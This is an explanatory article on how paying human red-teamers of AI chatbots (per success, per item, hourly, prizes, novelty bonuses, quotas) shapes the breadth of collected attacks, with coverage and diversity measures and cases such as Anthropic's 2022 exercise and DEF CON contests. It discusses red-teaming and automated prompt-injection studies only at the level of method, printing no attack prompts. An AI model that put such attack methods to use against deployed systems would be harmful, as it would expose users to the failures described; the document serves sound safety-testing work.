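# Paying red-teamers for breadth: quotas, novelty bonuses, hourly pay and model-assisted writing

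## What is paid red teaming, and how is the breadth of its results measured?

Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or hiring others to attack it, to find its weaknesses before an opponent does. The US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. AI developers now red-team their models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...".

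A chatbot's flaws are usually replies that its developer does not want, such as insults, help with a crime or dangerous medical advice. A red-teamer is a person whom the developer pays or invites to provoke such replies so that they can be recorded. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, lists contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers (people who take short tasks through an online platform) and ordinary users among those who do this work. The work carries risks, since repeated exposure to such material has psychologically harmed crowd workers and content moderators.

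Developers pay red-teamers for a collection of records, which is more useful when it is broad. A developer learns little more from a thousand insults obtained in the same way than from ten. Breadth has two parts. Coverage is the share of the planned kinds of harm that received enough attempts to judge the model. Diversity is how different the collected examples are from one another. The way red-teamers are paid affects both.

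### One attempt, from first message to stored record

Suppose a developer wants to know how its chatbot handles questions about health. It sends a red-teamer a task text that names a harm category, which is a kind of harm from a list the developer drew up beforehand. The category here is dangerous medical advice, and others might be harassment and fraud. The red-teamer writes a message, the model replies, and she usually goes on for several turns. When she thinks she has got the model to give dangerous advice, or has run out of ideas, she submits the conversation, which counts as one attempt.

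Someone then has to decide whether the attempt succeeded in making the model fail. The red-teamer may rate the reply herself, a second person may check her rating, or the developer may use an automatic judge, which is another model with a written rubric. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that ratings range from a simple flag (acceptable or not) to rubrics with many categories. In their simulations, which varied only the instructions given to an attacking model, a judge model rated each reply from 1 to 10, and they counted a rating of 6 or more as a success. They acknowledge that another judge could have produced completely different figures.

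*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated red teaming, defines the attack success rate as successes divided by attempts. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If a model gives one bad reply in a ten-turn conversation, the rate is 100% when an attempt is a conversation and 10% when it is a message. Rates from two exercises are comparable only if both count attempts the same way and use the same judge.

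The developer stores the messages, the replies, the category, the rating and the model version. It can then send the same messages to the next version to see whether the failure is still there. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks from its 2022 exercise for testing other models. The developer can also use the record to train a model to reply better, or to train a classifier (a program that sorts text into classes, here harmful and harmless) to catch harmful text.

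Paid red teaming is a form of adversarial data collection, in which people write inputs meant to make a particular model fail. An early example is Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set of 2021. Crowd workers tried to get a chatbot to use offensive language, in messages of at most 30 words, and marked whether each reply would be acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. The task text defined offensive language as hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Developers then trained classifiers on the set. Feffer and colleagues point out in a 2024 survey that data of this kind contain only certain types of offensive reply. A classifier can't learn from the data to detect harms that nobody collected.

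### Ways to pay

Red-teamers are paid for their submissions or their hours. Five arrangements are relevant here, and real exercises often combine them.

| Way to pay | What brings the money | What it rewards | What earns nothing extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per success | A judge agrees that the model failed | Any failure, so the easiest one again and again | Hard categories; attempts that show the model holding firm |
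| Per item | A finished conversation, whatever the result | Speed | Persistence and thought |
| By the hour | Time on the task | Patience, including with categories where failures are rare | Results, unless someone reviews the work |
| Prize or bounty | A top score, or a finding that meets published terms | The severe or spectacular failure, and a taste for risk | Everything below the line |
| Novelty bonus | A large distance from earlier examples | Being unlike what is already there | A useful second example of a known failure |

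Success-only pay is the pure form of the first row, with payment, bonuses or points given only for attempts that make the model fail. A novelty bonus is normally added to one of the other four. It needs a quality floor, a minimum level of harm that an example must reach before its novelty counts, because otherwise the easiest way to earn the bonus is to submit nonsense.

A quota (a set number of attempts or successes in each harm category) is an instruction rather than a way to pay, but it changes the effect of every payment method in the table. For example, under per-success pay with a quota of twenty successes per category, red-teamers earn nothing more from an easy category after the twentieth success.

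The best picture of what organisers offer comes from the review half of the 2026 paper. Feffer and colleagues collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 automated and 38 manual, and coded their instructions on thirteen dimensions, including incentives. Twelve of the manual exercises offered money and two offered a non-monetary incentive. The review lists no incentive for the other 24, but people in those exercises may still have been paid. The review could use only public reports, which vary widely in what they disclose, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions at all.

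Among papers that report how much they paid, the amounts vary widely. A South Korean study of stereotypes about provincial universities paid each participant $38 for a session of less than an hour. Another study paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours of attacking a computer system, or $200 an hour. Both paid fixed fees for a limited time, which in practice is close to hourly pay. Crowd workers in the Anthropic and Meta exercises received ordinary platform payment. A public competition with the UK's AI Security Institute offered prize money for testing AI agents and drew at least a thousand people. Some organisers added rewards for performance, while others appealed to conscience by telling participants that their work would help safety measures keep up with AI capabilities.

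The review describes incentives ranging from fixed payment and prizes to appeals of this kind, but does not include novelty bonuses. The evidence on those comes from experiments. The review sorts incentives only into monetary and non-monetary, so readers can't tell from it how many exercises paid per success.

Administrative rules can also act as incentives. One competition tied its scoring to the number of conversational turns and gave zero points to submissions above a set limit. This rewards testers for finding failures in a few turns and gives them nothing for failures that appear only late in a long conversation. Time limits, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks in the manual exercises, have a similar effect. The 2024 survey noted that some testers under time pressure kept returning to one risk area because harmful replies were easy to get there.

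In the review, 21 of the manual exercises sorted by target aimed at specific categories of harm, and five left the choice open. Most organisers therefore start with a list of harms, and can count the results to check whether they cover it.

### Counting by category

The number of attempts needed to cover a category depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to notice. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to 5% of the attempts in some category. The chance that ten attempts all miss the weakness is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With sixty attempts it falls to about 5%. A developer who wants to notice weaknesses of that size therefore needs about sixty attempts in each category, and more if the red-teamers copy one another, because the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent.

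Coverage can mislead in two ways, and *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a system that automatically writes prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads), addresses both. First, coverage grows with the number of examples, so the paper compares attackers only at equal sample sizes. Second, the system generates its attacks from the same list of categories that the researchers use to count coverage, so a high score might only reflect how the system produced the attacks. A human exercise has the same problem whenever the organiser assigns a category and then files the result under it. An independent reviewer who labels each conversation without seeing the assignment removes most of this problem.

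Coverage does not measure how evenly successes are spread across categories. Ecologists have long measured this with Shannon evenness, and *ASPIRE* (2026), another paper on attacks against agents, applies it to red-teaming results. If p is the share of successes in a given category, the Shannon entropy H is the sum of −p ln p over all categories. H reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K categories have equal shares. Evenness is H divided by ln K, so it runs from 0 (everything in one category) to 1 (an equal split).

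In an invented exercise with ten harm categories, 91 of 100 successes fall under harassment and one falls under each of the other nine. Harassment contributes −0.91 × ln 0.91, or about 0.086, to the entropy. Each single success contributes 0.046, and the nine together contribute 0.414. The total entropy is 0.500, and dividing it by ln 10 (2.303) gives an evenness of 0.22. A second exercise yields only 60 successes, six in each category, so its entropy equals ln 10 and its evenness is 1.00. The first exercise has 40 more successes, but the second is far better for testing all ten categories, because the first has only one example in each of nine categories.

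When calculating evenness, K should be the number of planned categories, including those with no successes. If an exercise produces successes in only three of ten planned categories, equally split, dividing the entropy by ln 3 gives a perfect 1.00, while dividing by ln 10 gives 0.48, which reflects the seven empty categories. Evenness also doesn't measure volume. Ten successes, one per category, would score 1.00, so evenness should be reported alongside the raw counts.

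*ASPIRE* adds a second index, Gini–Simpson, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. Squaring gives the biggest categories most of the weight, so the index mainly shows whether a few easy failures took up most of the effort. It is 0.17 for the first exercise above and 0.90 for the second. The paper also computes its indices separately for the attack's consequence, its method and its point of entry. Human exercises need the same separate measurements, because a collection can spread evenly over ten harms and still use the same trick for all of them.

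### Why attempts and successes need separate counts

Two quite different patterns of attempts could produce the evenness of 0.22 in the first exercise. In one version, the red-teamers made 100 attempts at harassment and two in each of the other nine categories. In another, they made 100 attempts in each of the ten categories. Both versions had 91 successes at harassment and one in each other category, so the evenness of the successes is the same. But the evenness of the attempts is 0.33 in the first version and 1.00 in the second.

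In the first version, the developer has learned very little about nine categories, because one success in two tries could mean a serious weakness or a fluke. In the second, it has learned that the model is weak on harassment and fairly strong elsewhere, where it fails about once per hundred attempts. The successes are then uneven because of the model, so it would be a mistake to change the pay to even them out.

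Coverage should therefore be measured across all attempts, including those that failed. Paying only for successes gives red-teamers no reason to submit failed attempts, which are also needed to calculate the attack success rate. Successes should still be counted separately, since they will make up most of a later test or training set.

### Measuring distance between examples

Counting records by category doesn't show how similar the records within a category are. Two records of harassment may be near-copies or have almost nothing in common. Researchers measure this similarity with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The usual distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and larger for less related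 texts.

A novelty score is the distance from a new example to the nearest earlier one. Suppose the first submission has nothing to compare with, and the second is a light rewording of it that scores 0.05. The third is on a different topic, 0.60 from the first and 0.62 from the second, so it scores 0.60. The order matters, since whichever of the two similar submissions arrives first looks original. A fairer way to judge a finished set is to average every example's distance to its nearest neighbour, whether earlier or later. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), a study of idea generation by language models, uses that average to measure local redundancy.

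The same study measures the mean distance from the centre of the set, where the centre is the example with the smallest total distance to all the others. This captures overall spread but can mislead when used alone. Suppose 100 successes are really two attacks, each in fifty wordings, with a distance of 0.02 between wordings of the same attack and 0.60 between the two groups. The mean distance from the centre is 0.31. If the 100 successes instead all differ from one another, with every pair 0.30 apart, it is 0.30, almost the same. The mean distance to the nearest neighbour shows the difference a developer cares about, at 0.02 for the first set and 0.30 for the second.

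Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, averages over all possible pairs and fails the same test (0.31 against 0.30). Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against it on broader evidence. They split diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the examples fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). They then built sets of 10,000 items, from artificial points and from Wikipedia sentences, in which only one of the three changed at a time, and checked whether each of 21 embedding measures put the sets in the right order. On average, mean pairwise distance agreed with the true order roughly half as well on the real sentences as on the artificial points. No measure responded to one component alone. For variety, they recommend two measures, one of which is the mean distance to the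 nearest neighbour, which they call Chamfer distance.

Their test used encyclopaedia sentences, which are very different from chatbot conversations, so the ranking may not carry over in detail to red teaming. A problem that does carry over is that some measures are sums over pairs or items, so they grow with the size of the set. An exercise that collects twice as much will look more diverse on these measures for that reason alone.

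### When a change of style looks like a new failure

An embedding reflects a text's style as well as its subject. A red-teamer might get the model to insult an invented neighbour, then ask for the same insult in the style of a business letter and again in verse. The embeddings of the three messages may be far apart, in which case a novelty bonus based on embedding distance would pay for all three, although they show the developer only one failure. *AutoPI* acknowledges that surface edits can inflate embedding distances and uses those distances only as an independent check. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly argues that automated attackers that pursue distance between embeddings need not produce variety in attack style or risk category.

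Sometimes a new style is a real finding. If the model refuses the plain request but complies with the same request written as a letter, the developer will want to know. But the distance doesn't show whether a new style is a finding of this kind. Measures of word overlap, such as the one *PersonaTeaming* uses as its main index of diversity, are even easier to change, because replacing words with synonyms is enough.

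Choosing what to embed can partly solve this problem. Su and colleagues tried a model that embeds texts by style and, as expected, it could not detect differences in meaning. Before measuring, *AutoPI* replaces the goal of each attack, and the names and numbers in it, with placeholders, leaving only the way the attack delivers its goal. A developer interested in varied harms could do the reverse and compare short, neutral summaries of the replies. Either way, someone must first decide which differences to pay for.

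For the same reason, breadth should be measured separately for inputs (what the red-teamer wrote) and outputs (what the model replied). Twenty different messages may all get the same stock paragraph from the model. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so one message sent twenty times may get twenty different replies. Input variety matters most for a set of test items, since the developer will send them to future models. Output variety matters for training a classifier that reads replies. A bonus based only on the distance between inputs would pay in full for twenty different messages that all got the same reply.

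### Estimating what nobody has found

All these measures describe only the records already collected. A developer would also like to know how many kinds of failure are still missing. Ecology has a tool for this too, since biologists who catch butterflies want to know how many species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (2018) applied the idea to software testing, treating each new kind of program behaviour as a species.

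The Chao1 estimator goes back to the statistician Anne Chao. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (2020) cites her 1984 paper on the number of classes in a population. The estimated total number of kinds is S + f1²/(2·f2), where S is the number of kinds seen so far, f1 is the number seen exactly once and f2 is the number seen exactly twice. If many kinds have been seen only once, this suggests that many others have not been seen at all.

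Suppose red-teamers have found 30 distinct kinds of failure, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The formula gives 30 + 144/12 = 42, so they have probably missed about 12 kinds.

If each kind turns up at random at its own steady rate, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen kinds is at least the square of the expected f1 divided by twice the expected f2. The two are equal only when all kinds turn up at the same rate. The figure of 42 is therefore best read as a minimum. A sister formula, Chao2, counts how many samples contain a kind instead of how often it occurs. *STADS* reports that Chao2 is also a lower bound on the total, and is unbiased as long as the very rare kinds are about equally easy to detect.

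The estimate is also unstable when counts are small. If three of the six kinds seen twice had turned up a third time, f2 would be 3 and the estimate would be 54. Someone must also first decide what makes two failures the same kind, which raises the earlier difficulties about style again.

Paying red-teamers also changes f1 and f2, the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If the organiser pays per success, and each person who found one of the 12 rare kinds repeats it once for a second payment, no kind has a single sighting. The estimate then drops to 30, the number of kinds already found, so the collection looks complete. If a novelty bonus instead leads people to withhold repeats, the six kinds seen twice become single sightings. Then f1 is 18 and f2 is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The usual correction for that case, S + f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), gives 183. The same 30 kinds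 of failure have produced estimates of 30, 42 and 183. People on hourly pay have no financial reason to repeat or avoid a kind, so their records are the safer basis for the estimate.

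## What goes wrong when only successful attacks are paid for?

A red-teamer who repeats a known failure for a second payment is responding sensibly to success-only pay. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this behaviour in general terms in a 1991 economics paper on jobs made up of several tasks. An employer can usually measure only part of what it wants, and if it ties pay to that part, employees shift effort to it from everything else. One of their examples is a schoolteacher who is paid according to pupils' test scores and so spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

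Holmström and Milgrom also showed that the best contract for such a job can be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. This result depends on time spent on one task reducing the time left for the others, and on people being willing to do some work without a bonus.

In red teaming, the measurable part is the number of successes, so the theory predicts that success-only pay will cost the developer breadth.

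### What a price per success means per hour

Suppose a success takes 5 minutes in an easy harm category and 30 minutes in a hard one, and the developer pays $4 for each. A red-teamer would earn $48 an hour in the easy category and $8 in the hard one. The developer would have to pay $24 per success in the hard category to make hourly earnings equal. If the red-teamer cared only about money, she would never work on the hard category at $20 per success, because she would earn only $40 an hour. At $30 she would earn $60 an hour and abandon the easy category. Real red-teamers differ in speed and get bored, so they would shift more gradually, but in the same direction.

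Even $24 per success is probably too little for the hard category, because someone who relies on the money would want extra pay for the risk of earning little in a given hour. If successes come at random, averaging two an hour in the hard category and twelve in the easy one, the chance of earning nothing in a full hour is e^−2, or about 14%, in the hard category and practically zero in the easy one. Both categories now pay $48 an hour on average, but the standard deviation of an hour's earnings is about $34 in the hard one and $14 in the easy one.

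Repetition further widens the gap in hourly earnings between easy and hard categories. Once a red-teamer has found an attack that works, she may need only a minute to reword it, so she can earn $240 an hour in the easy category. The hard category would have to pay $120 per success to match that. Refusing to pay for close copies would be cheaper.

The developer also has to know how long a successful attack takes in each category before it can set the right prices, and it hires red-teamers partly to find that out.

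### Beat the Machine

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost ran into this problem with a game they described in *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, searched for web pages that a classifier would get wrong. One classifier detected hate speech and another adult content, so that advertisers could keep their ads off such pages. The researchers most wanted to find hate speech that the classifier passed as harmless, a rare error that does the most damage.

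Participants earned 1 cent for every five addresses they submitted, and up to 50 cents for each address that the classifier had misjudged. A successful address was therefore worth up to 250 times as much as an unsuccessful one, which is close to success-only pay.

In the first version, players waited between a few minutes and a few hours for human judges to check each page, and couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The second version showed the classifier's result at once and credited provisional points, which turned into cash after a human check. Players then went for the wrong kind of error, harmless pages that the classifier labeled as hate speech, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it missed and earned the same bonus. Some also cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming that the classifier was wrong.

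In an example from the paper, 0.1% of pages contain hate speech, and the classifier mislabels 5% of pages with hate speech and 5% of pages without it. A random sample of 20,000 pages would then contain about 1,000 false alarms and one missed page of hate speech. The players searched for pages instead of drawing them at random, so their odds were different, but false alarms were still easier to find.

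Attenberg and colleagues responded by splitting the game into two tasks, one for each kind of error, which let the system immediately reject submissions of the wrong kind. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A player earned the full 50 cents if the classifier was wrong and almost certain, and proportionally less if it was wrong at 75% confidence. Players also earned a small bonus for a page that the classifier judged correctly but with little confidence.

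The final design found errors at a higher rate than the usual check, in which people inspect a sample of pages drawn equally from each band of the classifier's confidence. For adult content, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the inspected pages and on more than 25% of the pages that players submitted. For hate speech, it was wrong on 9% and 27%. The classifier had been fully confident in its answer for a quarter of the errors that players found.

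This comparison shows that paid search finds more errors than inspecting a sample. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the payment, because the players also chose their own pages and got immediate feedback. The researchers saw the drift towards easy errors during the design process and changed the rules, but they didn't run two payment schemes side by side.

They also tested whether the players' errors were systematic, and concluded that they were because a model trained on some of the errors did well on the rest. But the model would also do well if players had submitted many similar pages, since near-copies would end up in both the training and the test portions. Models trained on the players' errors were of little use on the errors from the sample, and the reverse was also true, so the players had found different weaknesses from those in the sample.

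### When a bonus buys better work

Randomised experiments have shown that bonuses can change how hard crowd workers try. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article with 20 inserted spelling errors. Everyone was offered 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Workers offered this bonus caught 1.3 more errors on average than those offered none. Paying the extra dollar unconditionally produced the same improvement but cost $1.50 per person instead of $0.97.

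In a second experiment, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect, and a bonus of a dollar worked only a little better than one of 50 cents. Setting the threshold for earning the bonus at 25% or 75% of the errors worked about equally well. A threshold of 100% did not clearly help, possibly because some people gave up.

Performance pay also improved results when people had to spot differences between pairs of images, but not when they transcribed handwriting or recordings of heavily accented speech. Ho and colleagues argue that performance pay helps when extra effort improves the result. People who spent longer did better on the two tasks where performance pay helped, but not on the transcription tasks. Workers already got about 95% of the handwritten words right, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but listening for longer didn't help them understand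 the accents.

Their model explains both findings by assuming that a worker compares the extra effort of careful work with the extra money she expects from it. Suppose, for example, that care raises her chance of having the work accepted from 90% to 100%, and her chance of a bonus from 20% to 70%. With a base payment of 50 cents and a bonus of a dollar, care raises her expected pay by 5 + 50 = 55 cents. Without the bonus it adds 5 cents, and with a 5-cent bonus it adds 7.5 cents. If she values the extra effort at 30 cents, she will be careful only for the one-dollar bonus. If care didn't change her chances, no bonus would persuade her to be careful.

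A developer can run a small pilot to decide where success pay makes sense. Ho and colleagues suggest paying a fixed price in the pilot and plotting the time people spend against the quality of their results. For red teaming, the developer should do this for each harm category. If more time doesn't produce more failures in a category, a success bonus there will mostly lead people to switch to other categories.

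These experiments can't show narrowing, though, because the workers had only one thing to do well. A red-teamer on success-only pay can be paid twice for the same failure unless the rules forbid it, whereas a proofreader can't be paid twice for the same spelling error.

When Ho and colleagues guaranteed the 50 cents to anyone who found a single error, people who were offered no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors than people offered neither a bonus nor the guarantee. Mechanical Turk lets buyers reject work and refuse to pay for it, and people without the guarantee apparently worked harder to avoid that. Red-teamers paid per conversation may similarly fear that the developer will reject conversations in which the model behaved well. They would then act as if only successful attacks were paid for, even though nobody intended it. The instructions should therefore state plainly that honest failed attempts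 earn the full amount.

### Repetition without a success bonus

Red-teamers in the 2022 Anthropic exercise, the best-documented case of paid red teaming from that period, repeated themselves, although they were not paid only for successful attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic recruited 307 people through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. The paper describes no bonus for success.

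Some crowd workers wrote a template sentence asking for an insult and submitted it repeatedly, changing only the words in its two blanks. Ganguli and colleagues blame the payment, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no comparison group to test it. It also concerns pay per item, which makes a quick template attractive whether or not it works. Paying only for successful attacks would stop rewarding templates that fail but would still reward those that succeed.

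The work was also unevenly distributed. About 50 of some 300 workers produced about 80% of the 38,961 attacks, roughly 620 each compared with about 30 each for everyone else, so most of the collection reflects the habits of a few dozen people. These figures count attempts, not successes. By a separate statistical estimate, some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. If only successes were paid for, those workers would earn more per hour and have more reason to stay, so the collection would probably depend on even fewer people.

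Red-teamers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, and they didn't all switch to the kinds that worked best. Attempts to get offensive language were among the most common, although requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often. Their pay didn't depend on success, so they had little reason to choose the attacks most likely to work. They may also have avoided subjects they found unpleasant, as the instructions encouraged.

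Bonuses for success would not have closed the gaps in the collection. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although their training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and they acknowledge that mentioning code might have prompted such attacks. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the collection.

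To test directly whether success-only pay narrows the results, researchers could randomly assign comparable red-teamers to success-only pay or a fixed fee, and give both groups the same model, harm categories and hours. They would then compare how evenly each group spread its attempts, as well as its successes, across those categories. Neither Anthropic nor Attenberg and colleagues ran such a test.

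### Scoring at public contests

Contests pay for success with prizes, and points decide who gets them. The largest early example was the public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, in August 2023. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the organisers' executive summary, reports that over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics.

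Each contestant had 50 minutes and a board of 21 tasks of varying difficulty, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a news summary of the event. That is less than two and a half minutes per task, so contestants had to choose which to attempt. Seven judges scored the submissions, and the winners received a graphics card. Contests with a board of this kind normally give more points for harder tasks. This is the same remedy as paying $24 for a hard success, and the organisers likewise have to guess the difficulty beforehand.

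ITPro Today counted 2,702 submissions, about 16% of the conversations the contestants held. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions that claimed to show faulty maths, 61% of those on geographic misinformation and 45% of those on legal misinformation. These percentages overstate how often the models failed, because contestants submitted only the conversations they thought worth submitting. If they had submitted 16% of their maths conversations, and none of the others contained a failure, the success rate per maths conversation would have been about 12%.

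The organisers did keep the conversations that nobody submitted and released them as a dataset, so anyone can judge them to find out how often the models resisted attacks. But the totals can't show whether the scoring pushed people towards easy tasks, because everyone played under the same rules and there was no comparison group. A high acceptance rate for faulty maths may mean that the models were weak at maths, that people who chose maths were good at recognising an error, or both.

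AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the organisers' notice for the 2024 event, described the 2023 contest as a search for single examples of bad behaviour. It said such examples can show where to look but are not a proper evaluation of a model.

GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile network operators' trade association, ranks people by the number of challenges they complete, as decided by two of three judges. Failed attempts don't reduce that number, but ties are broken by the share of submissions that succeeded. Someone near the top of the table therefore has a reason to hold back a doubtful attempt, which might have been the most informative one. However, if each challenge counts only once, the ranking also encourages breadth, because a contestant gains nothing by repeating a success and has to move on to another challenge.

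### What success pay does well

Paying only for successful attacks appeals to organisers because people can try whatever they like without failed attempts adding to the prize money. In spring 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a month-long contest against 22 models that could act as agents. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. That is about $2.77 per success, or less than 10 cents per attempt. An organiser paying for each attempt could not have afforded nearly that many. These figures leave out the cost of the platform and judging, and the cost per success counts repeated successes as if each were new.

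Gray Swan ran the contest on its own platform, so the totals include failed attacks. A developer that logs every message can calculate an attack success rate even if it pays only for successes. But logging doesn't make people try hard categories. Gray Swan named 44 harmful behaviours in advance and released them in four waves, so contestants regularly had new targets.

Success pay also filters out empty attempts. Someone who submits only a greeting and a polite reply earns nothing, whereas pay per conversation would give them the full rate. This filter depends on judging success reliably. In the Anthropic exercise, three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks for success on a five-point scale. Ganguli and colleagues used Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how far the reviewers and the original red-teamer agreed. Kappa was 0.32 on the full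 scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone, it was at most 0.55.

At that level of agreement, a bonus would often depend on which reviewer happened to read the conversation. Anthropic's red-teamers rated their own attacks and had no financial reason to exaggerate. A $4 bonus for each success would have given them one, so a developer that pays for success also has to pay for independent review. Clear-cut failures, such as a wrong sum, are easier to judge than subtle ones, such as slightly misleading medical advice, so red-teamers who want to be sure of their money would learn to prefer the clear-cut ones.

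The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON event still paid for success but changed what counted as a success. Contestants wrote reports on flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead of submitting single bad replies. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people took part, and a panel from the model's safety programme awarded cash to those who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. A second report of the same flaw should earn nothing under that rule, because the documentation would already cover it. Because the panel belonged to the developer and was judging the developer's own documentation, the organisers arranged for independent experts to help settle disputes.

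## Does assigning harm categories or quotas widen coverage?

A developer that can't work out the right price for a hard category can tell each red-teamer which category to work on. If it assigns sixty conversations on dangerous medical advice and sixty on fraud, and people follow the instructions, both categories get sixty attempts however hard they are. But people may not follow the instructions, and the attempts within a category may be similar to one another. Harms that the developer left off the list may also get no attempts.

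### From a list of harms to a full grid

The organiser first chooses which parameters to vary. One is nearly always the harm category. Others might be the group the harm targets or the purpose for which the red-teamer pretends to use the chatbot. A program fills in a template with a value for each parameter to produce a parameterised instruction, which is the task text for one conversation. Each combination of values, such as harassment of older people, is called a cell, so ten harm categories and eight groups make 80 cells.

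The program picks the cell at random. If red-teamers chose their own, the best ones might all choose fraud, and a high success rate for fraud could then reflect their skill instead of a weakness in the model.

Purely random draws fill the grid unevenly. With 4,800 conversations and 80 cells, the average is 60 per cell, but the standard deviation is almost 8, so about one cell in six gets 52 or fewer. A shuffled list that contains every cell exactly 60 times avoids this by giving each cell a quota of 60.

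The quota should count attempts rather than successes. If the organiser asked for twenty successes per cell, red-teamers would need about 40 attempts in a cell where the model fails half the time, and about 2,000 where it fails once in a hundred. In the second cell they would run out of time or start claiming doubtful successes. A quota of attempts takes about the same amount of work in every cell, and sixty attempts with no success is a useful result.

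The organiser then needs to keep a running count, for each cell, of conversations assigned, submitted, and confirmed by an independent reviewer to be about the assigned harm. A cell can fall short because no suitable person was available, people declined the subject, or conversations drifted away from the assigned harm. The program can reissue instructions for cells that are short, and the organiser should report any that never filled.

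Assignment also affects what people earn. If a program pays only for successful attacks, a red-teamer assigned to a hard category earns less through no fault of her own, so she has a reason to skip it. Paying for time or honest attempts removes that reason.

### Why combinations multiply the work

Ten harm categories need 600 conversations if each gets sixty attempts, which will probably reveal a weakness that appears in 5% of attempts. The same assurance for each category against each of eight groups takes 4,800, and adding three levels of pressure on the model raises that to 14,400. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, a red-teaming method from Google DeepMind, state that to get reliable results for every combination of two parameters, the sample must grow with the product of the number of values each can take.

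Testing each parameter separately would be much cheaper, but it can miss a weakness entirely. For example, a model might produce stereotypes in 10% of conversations about majority women, 30% about minority women, 30% about majority men and 10% about minority men. With equal numbers of conversations about each group, the rate is 20% for women, men, the majority and the minority. Testing those four labels separately would show no difference, although the model fails three times as often for minority women and majority men as for the other two groups.

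If the developer has good reason to think that two parameters don't interact in this way, it can add the second without collecting more conversations. For example, it could randomly assign one of three levels of pressure to each of the 4,800 conversations above, giving 1,600 at each level, which is plenty to compare the levels overall. But each combination of category, group and level would have only 20 conversations, and 20 attempts have about a 36% chance of missing a weakness that appears in 5% of attempts.

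### Rules, target groups and words

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used an early form of assignment that specified only which rule to break. They trained a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. For each conversation, they gave the participant a different rule, asked them to get the chatbot to break it, and then had them judge whether it had. The researchers kept each rule short enough to understand on its own because participants saw a new one each time.

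Sparrow's untrained predecessor rarely produced harmful language unless users provoked it, so the researchers couldn't base their rules on failures they had already seen. Instead, they took likely harms from earlier literature and had people look for them. Assigning people a rule against a defined harm also let the researchers measure how often the trained chatbot broke it, which was in 8% of the conversations. They capped the amount of data on sensitive topics and let people skip rules without penalty. Both measures protect participants, but they also make the most distressing categories the most likely to end up short of data.

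Asking people to keep a list in mind has a weaker effect than assigning them categories or quotas. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write entries to fool a hate speech classifier and gave them a list of 29 identities to focus on. In the three rounds for which the dataset records targets, 2,278 entries attacked Black people and 2,192 attacked women, but only 410 attacked Arabs, the tenth most common target. The kinds of hate were even more uneven, with 9,907 entries insulting or demeaning a group and only 207 expressing support for hateful people or organisations.

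The same project also showed how a demand for coverage can backfire. Some annotators wrote a fixed sentence and changed only the identity in it. They told the researchers they did this partly to exploit the classifier's weaknesses and partly to make sure they covered the different identities. Anthropic's crowd workers, by contrast, had used templates to finish more tasks. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates. In the second round they also assigned particular kinds of difficult example, and some annotators met these requirements with unrealistic entries. The researchers then changed the guidance to stress realism and had annotators base later entries on real hateful content from the web.

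A quota can produce sixty versions of the same entry, so the organiser should also measure diversity within each cell and assign each cell to several people. A classifier trained on entries from the second round did well on further entries by the same ten annotators, but much worse on entries by annotators whose work was not in its training data.

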